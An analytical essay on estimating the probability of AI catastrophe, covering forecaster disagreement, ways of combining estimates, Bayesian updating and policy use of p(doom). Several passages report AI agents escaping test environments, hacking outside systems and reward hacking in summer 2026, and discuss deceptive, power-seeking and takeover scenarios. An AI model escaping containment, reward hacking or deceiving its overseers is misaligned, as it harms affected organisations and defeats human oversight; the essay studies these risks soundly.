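The two groups' dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One commenter on the results suggested that anyone who expects a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that when an argument fails to persuade clever people with a record of good predictions, that is a very strong sign it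 is too weak.

The sceptics' refusal to change their minds is strong evidence against the argument only if a sound argument would probably have persuaded them. Suppose a sound argument had a 30% chance of persuading them and an unsound one had a 10% chance. Their refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.8, which is slight evidence against the argument. When people distrust all arguments of a certain kind, their rejection of a particular one is weak evidence about whether it is sound. The concerned group's refusal to adopt the sceptics' view is weak evidence for the same reason.

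### Whether a good record carries over

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy that most AI researchers lack, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they earned that record on questions that resolved within about two years. The institute included questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 in its 2022 tournament partly to find out whether people who forecast well in the near term also do so over longer periods.

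In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-range indicators. If two groups make similar predictions for this decade, they will be about equally accurate, so their scores may not help us decide which group to believe about 2100.

Short records also can't test very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens. The forecaster would then look excellent despite being wrong by a factor of ten each time. Much of the argument between sceptics and the middle position is about probabilities in this range.

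People also report small probabilities unreliably. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee commenting under the institute's announcement thought the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's experts and superforecasters, but another commenter pointed out that this doesn't establish how much weaker. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody yet knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

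Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Their accuracy may be a sign of good judgement, though it measures knowledge of other people's opinions. However, a commenter noticed that some of the most accurate forecasting groups of recent years put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does. The commenter warned that the pattern rested on a handful of cases and suited their own views.

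A superforecaster's record is probably most useful for the parts of the problem that resemble ordinary forecasting, such as how quickly governments react or companies adopt a product, but it is a poor basis for putting the existential risk from AI at 0.1% rather than 1%.

### Copied numbers

Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 AI models from 33 developers in November 2026 (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%.

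The models may agree so closely because they trained on much of the same text, including published polls. Their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk leaves open whether that reflects some understanding of what such systems can do, but thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Readers should treat the 241 answers as closer to one answer, and as repeating surveys that they can consult directly.

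People also copy each other's estimates. Hubinger says more than 10%, Nanda says at least 10%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", adding that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate. They may have reached similar figures separately, or 10% may have become the number a worried but moderate person gives. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

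Whether agreement is independent can make an enormous difference. Suppose two people both start at 1%, and each then finds evidence ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming. Each now has odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. If they found the same evidence, 9% is the right answer for the pair. If they found separate pieces, someone who knows both should multiply the two ratios:

(1/99) × 10 × 10 = 100/99, or about 50%

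Averaging two estimates of 9% gives 9%, even if the two people relied on separate evidence that together justifies 50%. Whether their agreement should strengthen a conclusion therefore depends on what each estimate is based on. In the debate about AI, most people have read the same arguments and seen the same experiments, so agreement between them usually adds little.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

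Suppose that a reader wants to give the two groups from 2023 equal weight. The plain average of their estimates is:

(20% + 0.12%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. An estimate of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%

The two rules give answers that differ sixfold. The plain average is right for a reader who believes that only one group understands the situation but has no idea which. For that reader, the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%. A reader who trusts one group more can give its estimate more weight. Someone who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right gets 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%. To get below 1%, they would have to be more than 95% sure.

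The geometric mean of the odds makes more sense when equally good judges have looked at the same evidence and made unrelated mistakes in weighing it. Suppose the correct odds are 1 to 9, and one person overstates the evidence threefold while another understates it threefold. Their estimates are 25% and 3.6%. The errors cancel in the geometric mean, which gives 10%, while the plain average gives 14%. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the two people combine their estimates before or after hearing new evidence, provided they agree on its likelihood ratio.

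It is too sensitive to very small numbers. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the combined estimate would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.5%, and people are bad at telling such numbers apart. A single answer of 0% makes the combined estimate zero, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the rule gives no result. AI Impacts received both answers in its 2023 survey. The plain average has the opposite fault, since it would stay at about 10% even if the sceptics had said one in a billion.

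Survey reports often quote the median, which avoids both problems by ignoring how extreme the outlying answers are, but this also discards information. In the 2024 survey the median was 10%, but a reader who adopted the view of a randomly chosen researcher would end up with 18.3% on average. Similar choices arise with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that turning the answers into a single curve takes several judgement calls.

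For the two groups from 2023, the plain average seems the better rule. They read the same material for eight weeks and understood each other, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, which looks much more like the result of incompatible worldviews than of random error. However, there is no good reason to weight the groups equally. The institute chose to recruit eleven people for each side, so the 10% average doesn't show how informed opinion as a whole divides. A reader who averages the estimates still has to judge the arguments to choose the weights.

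### Estimating before deferring

It is therefore better to write down an estimate, with its outcome, deadline and main steps, before looking at anyone else's. Someone who has seen a figure of 10% will find it hard to forget, and if they adopt it and repeat it in the next survey, they make the consensus look stronger without adding independent evidence.

Having a separate estimate also makes partial deference possible. A forecaster who reached 5% alone, and who trusts that work as much as the two groups from 2023 put together, can give it half the weight:

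0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.25 × 0.12% ≈ 7.5%

Deferring to someone's overall estimate means accepting everything that went into it. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict AI. Anyone who adopts their low estimate also relies on that political forecast, perhaps without agreeing with it. A forecaster's financial interests matter too. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

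It is usually safer to defer on single steps, to whoever is likely to know most about each. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises reached a lower total than he did, 1% against 5%, but gave higher figures for feasibility (80%) and incentives (90%). Those are questions about technology and markets, where a general forecaster's skill should help. Someone who took only those two numbers from them, and kept Carlsmith's for the rest, would get:

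0.80 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7%

Deferring to the sceptical forecasters on those two steps raises Carlsmith's estimate, while deferring to their total would cut it to a fifth.

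## Revising the estimate when evidence arrives

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% is giving it odds of 1 to 4. If they then learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the odds become 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. If someone who starts at 95% learns something that is half as likely if a catastrophe is coming, their odds fall from 19 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, and their probability falls only to about 90%. The second person has responded to the evidence as much as the first, because both changed their odds by a factor of two, but that factor covers fewer percentage points close to 0% or 100%.

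Choosing the factor is the hard part. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that explicit updating is sound but works only if people keep its assumptions in mind. One assumption is that each rival view is definite enough to make some event more or less likely. "AI is dangerous" predicts almost nothing about next year, but "training against misbehaviour mostly teaches models to hide it" predicts quite a lot.

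### Today's estimate and later ones

Suppose the person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% is waiting for the result of a safety test. They think a bad result is 60% likely if catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't.

chance of a bad result: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 36%

estimate after a bad result: 0.12 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 33%

estimate after a good result: 0.08 ÷ 0.64 = 12.5%

average of the two, weighted by their chances: 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%

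The average always comes back to the present estimate. If it came to 25%, the person would already have reason to say 25%.

It can still be possible to predict which way an estimate will probably move. Here it has a 64% chance of falling. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Their confidence will almost certainly rise to 100%, but the 1% chance that it falls to zero balances the likely small rise.

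The rule also limits how worried people can expect to become. The chance that a credence will ever multiply by some number can't be more than one divided by that number. Someone at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. That figure leaves at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called his number too generous, and doubts that such estimates make sense at all.)

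Falls in the estimate have no matching limit. Someone at 10% can reasonably expect a 60% chance of dropping to 5%, as long as they expect a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. For people who are nearly certain of doom, the limit applies to increases in their estimate of survival. Someone at 95% gives survival a 5% chance, so they should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever come down to 50%.

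### Waiting to be frightened

Carlsmith wrote the essay because he kept seeing people break the averaging rule. They expected AI to improve quickly and weren't very worried, and then a new model impressed them and they became much more worried. He imagines someone in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate should already be:

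0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 42%

But GPT-6 is still an abstraction to them, so they feel no fear and say 10%, leaving out a reaction they could have predicted.

He had made this mistake himself. His 5% for catastrophe by 2070 and his 65% for feasibility together implied that if the dangerous kind of AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. Soon after publishing, he realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. This is probably part of why he raised his 5% estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

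The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for respectable opinion to change. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If they think there is a 10% chance that one will, and that this would raise their estimate to 2%, their estimate today should be at least 0.2%, more than twice what they claim.

A future reaction deserves this weight only if the person expects it to be reasonable. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but that is no reason to change their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future reaction to AI because he will have seen much more by then. He accepts that he should also worry less if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected.

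Social pressure is a harder case. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that rational people can break the averaging rule. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disagrees and discusses his example of a man with no opinion on whether abortion is wrong or whether guns increase safety. The man knows that he will soon become either a Republican who believes both claims or a Democrat who rejects both, so he can predict that he will grow more confident that the two claims are true or false together. People starting a job in AI safety may be able to make a similar prediction about their p(doom). They should raise their estimate now if they expect their new colleagues to show them good evidence, but distrust the later figure if they expect only social pressure to change their minds.

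Some people who think doom is unlikely should still expect to become more worried for a while. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign one mile down. They will probably reach that point and see no sign, which raises their risk to 10%. People who expect advanced AI to arrive and probably to be safe are in a similar position. But the missing sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, so a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% must either have seen something unexpected or have started too low.

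How often an estimate should move is less clear. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues for many small changes. If people will eventually learn the answer, the averaging rule implies that the squares of all the changes must add up, on average, to p × (1 − p). For an estimate that starts at 20%, that total is 0.16, which is equivalent to about 1,600 changes of one percentage point. A commenter doubted that events would unfold like a random walk, but the rule doesn't require this, since a single jump from 20% to 60% also contributes 0.16.

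### The incidents of summer 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the best known of several cases in which AI agents under test reached outside systems without permission. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they can't prevent their models from escaping test environments and doing harm.

Two people who both put the risk at 20% beforehand can revise it in opposite directions after the same incidents. One thinks such incidents are a sign that developers can't control their systems' goals, and were 60% likely that summer if catastrophe is coming and 30% likely if it isn't. This person goes up to 33%. The other expects a real catastrophe to come without warning, from a system clever enough to behave until it can win, and thinks clumsy, visible failures are more typical of a world where people have time to learn.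 This person gives the incidents a 30% chance if catastrophe is coming and 45% if it isn't, and goes down to about 14%. (All these likelihoods are invented for illustration.) Both did the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what the years before a catastrophe would look like.

Someone who sees the break-in as an ordinary security failure would call it equally likely on both views and stay at 20%. Someone who had been sure since 2025 that agents would eventually escape from a test would do the same. If the second person became much more worried in July, they were probably making the mistake that Carlsmith describes.

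Greenblatt and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued about the size of this ratio in Patel's *Ryan Greenblatt*. They debated whether the reward hacking at Hugging Face (pursuing a high score by means the developers never intended) is evidence that superintelligences would team up to take over the world. An agent that breaks into a website to do well on a test may have no goal beyond the test. The incident is strong evidence about takeover only if the same habit would lead a far more capable system to seize control of whatever determines its score.

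The mostly cooperative behaviour of the models people use every day is evidence on the other side. Hubinger treats it as weak evidence about superintelligence. That position is consistent, but if good behaviour by weak systems is nearly worthless as evidence of safety, most bad behaviour by weak systems should be weak evidence of danger. The person who went up to 33% after the incidents would have had to drop to 12.5% after a summer without any. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, a policy that violates the averaging rule.

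An incident can be much stronger evidence than a quiet month. If an incident is 2% likely in a given month when catastrophe is coming and 1% likely when it isn't, seeing one doubles the odds of catastrophe, while a quiet month lowers them by only about 1%. Rare failures can therefore outweigh a long run of good behaviour. But developers also find failures more easily as they test more agents, so a rise in reports may partly reflect more testing. And several incidents with one cause, such as poorly isolated test environments, shouldn't each double the odds, since three separate doublings would raise a 20% estimate to 67%.

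Developers' low ratings of the risk from current models should change the estimate of existential risk little, because a developer could truthfully give a low rating whether or not a later system turned out to be catastrophic. The ratings are evidence against a catastrophe in the next few months, when only current models could cause one.

The response to the incidents has moved estimates too. Robins reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, signed a statement in July calling for the US government to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The statement is evidence that people who know the systems well are worried, but it also makes a slowdown more likely. A developer's pause after an incident is also ambiguous, because it shows that the safeguards failed but that the company was willing to stop. A pause is more reassuring if the company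 fixes the problem before restarting and if its competitors stop too.

It helps to revise the estimate for each step before revising the total. Suppose a person thinks alignment is 50% likely to fail and that, if it does, people are 40% likely to fail to contain the system, for a total risk of 20%. After seeing new evidence, they might raise the first figure to 60% and lower the second to 33%. The total is still about 20%, although they have changed their mind about both questions.

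### Robins's move from 3% to 17%

Liam Robins was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he first published his p(doom). Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, used the "Doom Train", a list of eleven reasons why doom might not happen, which Liron Shapira compiled for his show *Doom Debates*. He gave a probability to most of the reasons and combined them to get 30.6%. Within weeks he had read an Anthropic paper on misaligned agents and cut the chance that AI would be aligned without special effort from 40% to 15%, which raised the combined figure to 37.5%.

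He didn't believe a number that high, so he multiplied it by three discount factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters gave very low estimates, and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried. The result was 2.76% in the first version and 3.38% after the revision.

In August 2026 he published an estimate of 17.42%. Only three of his answers about AI had changed. The last column shows how each change alone would have affected the 37.5%, based on a reconstruction of his chart that reproduces his published totals.

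| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Effect alone, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | +4.4 |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | +4.4 |
| People will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% | −3.5 |

Together the changes took his combined figure from 37.5% to 42.2%. The summer's incidents affected two of the steps, in opposite directions. He thought it less likely that intelligent systems would be good, since some had done things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking other organisations. But he became more hopeful that people would stop a dangerous system, because the warning shots had come early and governments and companies were paying attention. The incidents make a gradual increase in danger more likely, but a sudden jump from harmless AI to lethal AI could still come later, so his claim that the past year has "disproven" that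 fear is too strong.

The steps explain very little of the increase in his final estimate. In odds, the combined figure rose by a factor of only 1.2, while the final estimate rose by a factor of 6. If he had kept the old discounts, he would have ended up at 3.8%. He says that most of the increase came from changing the method.

The old method did need changing, because Robins had applied his discounts to the probability instead of the odds. One reader pointed out that the discounts multiply to 0.09 (0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6), so even a starting probability of 100% would have come out at about 9%. Applied to the odds, the same discounts turn a probability of 37.5% into 5.1%.

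Robins also counted some doubts more than once in his discounts. Superforecasters give low estimates partly because the world usually changes slowly and past fears did not come true. Robins had already discounted for that history, and had also given people a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous AI. The forecasters could see as well as he could that developers were carrying on. Keeping only the superforecaster discount and applying it to the odds gives 10.7%.

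The two men discussed this in a debate Shapira recorded, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Shapira objected that the discounts weren't independent and that someone could as easily think of extra factors that would raise the estimate. He also asked how humanity's survival so far could be evidence, since people in a doomed world would also observe it until the end. Robins conceded that it wasn't a proper likelihood ratio. By the end he had softened the three discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate from 3% to 8% without any change to his answers about AI. His gut feeling had been about 3% before they went through the discounts, so he may have chosen discounts that led back to that figure, though he denied this.

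In 2026 he dropped the discounts for history and for insiders. Removing the insider discount is right if, as he concluded, developers' silence had never meant much, since people may see a risk and carry on because of competition or ambition. If their silence had been evidence of safety, their warnings should now be evidence of danger, and removing the discount would not be enough.

He kept the superforecasters and gave them 60% of the weight. Their median estimate was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, so his calculation was:

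0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

He now applies only one discount, so he no longer multiplies overlapping doubts together. The answer now depends mostly on the 60% weight, which he calls largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would give 9%, and 40% would give 26%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds with his 60% weight would give 4.9%. About 9 of the 42 percentage points in the combined figure come from futures where AI isn't hostile but things go badly anyway, and in 2025 he said his figure for that step was based on "nothing but vibes".

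Publishing the steps made it possible to check all of this. *My AI vibes are shifting* records a revision in the other direction, from 5% to 1%, and a commenter couldn't see how the listed reasons justified it. A fall of that size requires evidence that is about five times as likely if the world is safe as if it isn't.

### Which events would be most informative

An alarming event is a poor thing to wait for if it almost certainly won't happen. In *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 report for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events that were both reasonably likely and likely to change people's minds. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. They then asked small groups how likely the most promising events were, and how each would change their estimate of the chance that AI will reduce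 humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The experts' initial estimates averaged 17%, and the superforecasters' averaged 0.25%.

| Event | Experts: chance, and effect on estimate | Superforecasters: chance, and effect on estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, moving freely or going online | 37%, × 1.9 | 16%, × 13 |
| By 2030, investigators of a costly incident find that a leading lab's AI behaved deceptively | 66%, × 1.1 | 32%, × 3.2 |
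| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 54%, × 1.4 | 38%, × 2.4 |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people against anyone's intention, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | Not asked | 6%, × 23 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 46%, × 1.5 | 34%, × 0.8 |

In the last row, one event again moves people in opposite directions. Experts probably took the absence of an aligned system to mean that alignment had failed. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters took it to mean that nobody had built general AI.

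The largest multipliers are averages across forecasters, and no single person could consistently hold them. By the averaging rule, an event with a 16% chance can raise a person's estimate at most about sixfold, so the × 13 must come from a few extreme answers. One superforecaster gave the event in the first row a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%.

Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while experts also learned a lot from questions about alignment. Both groups rated the question in the first row as the most informative for 2030, but McCaslin and colleagues calculated that its answer would settle only about 1.3% of the experts' uncertainty and 3.6% of the superforecasters'. Still, the new questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

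Only eight superforecasters and eleven experts rated the questions, and each expert saw only some of them. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The researchers also chose worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, so nobody can tell whether the groups differed because of their training or their prior views.

Several events together could change the estimate much more than one would. The superforecasters considered four of the worst events and said their estimate would be about eleven times as high if all four happened and roughly 70% lower if none did.

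The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the event in the third row, since hacking counts as power-seeking under the detailed rules. But for the event to count, the developers must also try to disable or destroy a system that cost more than $5 million, and containing a group of agents may not qualify. If it did, the experts would raise their estimate from 17% to about 24%, based on their average answer.

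### What should move a middle estimate

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to p(doom) by separating two kinds of estimate. Researchers can measure how often current alignment methods fail, or when models deceive people, but they can't measure the chance that humanity dies out. A forecaster who wants to use those measurements has to judge what each would imply about the final outcome. For someone between several per cent and a half, these observations should usually count:

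| Subject | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | Models hide bad aims better after developers train against them | Newer models behave better even when they can't tell that people are testing them |
| Containment | Agents gain money, computing power or copies of themselves, and nobody notices for weeks | Skilled independent teams repeatedly fail to get agents past the safeguards |
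| AI research | AI automates the work of AI researchers sooner than expected, and progress speeds up sharply | AI does most of the research, but progress hardly speeds up |
| Supervision | People can't tell sound alignment research by AI from convincing mistakes | New methods reliably catch errors that researchers have planted in work too hard to check directly |
| Human response | Companies restart after a serious incident with the same safeguards | Governments enforce limits, and outside inspectors confirm that companies obey them |

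How much a person should revise their estimate depends on what they already expected. In Dwarkesh's interview, Greenblatt said that he expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and perhaps then to make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. Someone who shares that forecast has already included the danger in their estimate, so they should become only a little more worried if it comes true on time. If it came true in 2028, they should become more worried, because people would have had less time to prepare. Someone who thought it had a 5% chance of happening before 2040 should revise their estimate much more.

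The safest way to make these judgements honestly is to write them down before the evidence arrives. The person at 20% who is waiting for a test result can record that a bad result will raise their estimate to 33% and a good one will lower it to 12.5%. If the result is good and they find a reason to stay at 20%, they will at least know that they have departed from what they wrote.

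## Deciding what the number can be used for

Someone who has put the risk at 10% might use the figure to choose a career, argue for a law or explain to a reporter why they are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, but they want governments to disregard them. They first argued this in 2024, and Normal Tech reissued the essay in 2026 because talk of p(doom) was influencing policy more than ever. They are writing for people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers, who usually deal with forecasts from tested methods. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

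### The case against using it in policy

A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. Restricting the open release of AI models, for instance, would harm the people and companies who benefit from those models, and an official who did it because of a forecast would have to explain the forecast. Normal Tech considers the ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and finds that none of them works for AI catastrophe.

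We can't estimate the probability of losing control of AI by generalising from past cases, because no set of past cases is similar enough. For asteroids, scientists can deduce the probability of a catastrophe from a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects progress in AI, and governments' responses to it, with the chance of losing control.

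That leaves estimates based on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Their written reasons contained speculation that anyone might offer and no quantitative model.

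A good record on other questions doesn't help much, because scoring barely punishes people who exaggerate rare events. Imagine two forecasters who somehow know the true probability of everything. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, and so calls a one-in-a-million event 1%. The number of forecasts needed to show that the first is better depends on that floor, and on the scoring rule:

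logarithmic score: about 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million forecasts

Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome): about 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion

The same formula requires fewer forecasts for larger probabilities. With a floor of 10%, about 10,000 would be enough on the logarithmic score. The argument therefore undermines a choice between 1% and one in a million more than a choice between 10% and 1%, although nobody has made 10,000 forecasts about anything resembling an AI takeover.

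Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer reporting the high end of their range. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict freedom. That assumption matters to their argument, because someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else would put the burden on the companies.

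### Replies to the critique

The essay calls restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander, a reader, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident of that claim either. He accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

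A decision about AI risk implies a probability even if nobody states one. A minister who rejects a safety law as too expensive has judged that removing the danger is worth less than the law would cost. Writing that judgement down at least lets other people see it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a democratic government needs more than a favourable expected outcome to justify restricting people. That is a reasonable point about legitimacy, but it doesn't make the minister's implied estimate any more reliable than a published one.

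Vague words can also conceal disagreement. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from a techno-optimist, and use the example to show that people interpret the same number very differently. The example is at least as good an argument for giving numbers, because if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

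A range with reasons is also easier to challenge than an expression of concern. Soares could dispute the 40% that Carlsmith gave one premise because Carlsmith had published it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept part of this argument, want forecasters to explain their process and evidence. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only an aggregate figure.

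The warning about false precision is strongest when an expert gives the public a bare number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that most people who hear Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk at 10% will take this for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) explains that the probabilities people usually meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a well-understood procedure. If a financial adviser told a client that their portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

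Even an accurate number may leave out what a decision maker needs. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They didn't think seriously about what form it would take, so they could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government can't decide from a p(doom) of 10% alone whether to spend its money on guarding laboratories or on checking AI research for sabotage. Estimates for the separate steps are more useful for that decision.

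### Imprecise credences

Someone whose evidence doesn't support a single figure can give a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities that the person considers compatible with the evidence, without preferring any one of them. Used this way, "3% to 30%" doesn't mean that the answer is probably near the middle.

*We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations, distinguishes risk, where past cases give a known distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no cases to build one from. It classes existential threats as uncertainty, but allows percentages if everyone understands that they express personal confidence.

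A commenter on Christiano's 2023 list reserved 33% for outcomes that fit none of the commenter's categories. Within the other 67%, the commenter gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and thought AI systems had a 40% chance of taking over before anyone solved alignment. This reconstruction reproduces the published totals:

takeover: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.40 ≈ 24%

catastrophe through misuse: 0.67 × 0.10 ≈ 7%

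neither: 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 36%

The commenter put doom at 31% and left another 33% for unclassified outcomes. If all of those turned out to be catastrophes, the figure for doom would be 64%, so the estimate works as a range from 31% to 64%. Even the 33% is rather precise for outcomes the commenter couldn't describe. The commenter didn't find explicit credences very useful and offered these mainly to convey that takeover is a real possibility.

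Using a range instead of a single number can leave a decision open. A person should support a measure that is worthwhile at every figure in the range and oppose one that is worthwhile at none. If a measure is worthwhile at only some figures, they need another rule, such as preparing for the worst figure or using the midpoint, though the midpoint brings back the single number they were trying to avoid. A range of 0% to 100% would leave almost every decision open, so both ends of a range need reasons too.

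### When precision matters

On a simple cost-benefit view, a safety measure is worthwhile if:

risk × share of the risk that it removes > cost

The lowest risk at which a measure is worth its cost is that cost, as a fraction of what a catastrophe would destroy, divided by the share of the risk the measure removes. If a measure halves the risk and costs 1% of what is at stake, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2%. If it costs 10%, the threshold is 20%.

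| Measure | Pays off above | Net benefit at a 5% risk | Net benefit at a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk, costs 1% | 2% | +1.5% | +19% |
| Halves the risk, costs 10% | 20% | −7.5% | +10% |

People at 5% and 40% should both support the cheaper measure, so they don't need to argue about p(doom) before adopting it. Their disagreement matters for the more expensive measure because its threshold lies between their estimates. It therefore makes sense to find the threshold first and refine the estimate only if the plausible range crosses it. The commenter's range of 31% to 64% is above both thresholds, so that person could support both measures without resolving the mysterious 33%.

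A reader replying to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thought that risk estimates of 2% and 17% justify very similar policies, since both are reason to try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is right for measures that sacrifice less than about 2% of what is at stake. But someone who puts the risk at 17% should be willing to give up over eight times as much as someone who puts it at 2%, so the two could still disagree about a long halt to development.

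The formula leaves a good deal out:

- It measures cost and loss in the same unit. If only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, 1% is equivalent to 80 million deaths. Most safety rules cost far less. One that costs the equivalent of 80,000 deaths and removes only a hundredth of the risk would pay off above 0.1%.
- It assumes that people agree about what the measure achieves. A reader of Normal Tech pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that p(doom) by itself doesn't tell them.
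- It ignores side effects. A measure that pays for itself in other ways is worthwhile even at zero risk, while one that delays medical advances costs more than its budget.
- It treats the choice as final, although waiting may bring better evidence or make action impossible.
- It goes by expected value alone. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

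The comparison with Pascal has some force at very low probabilities. If the risk is one in a million, halving it would save an expected 4,000 of the people now alive. Including 8 trillion future people raises that to about 4 million, and there is no obvious limit to how many future people to count. The case for acting at 10% doesn't rely on future generations or tiny probabilities, although it still depends on whether the 10% is reasonable.

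### What the three camps advocate

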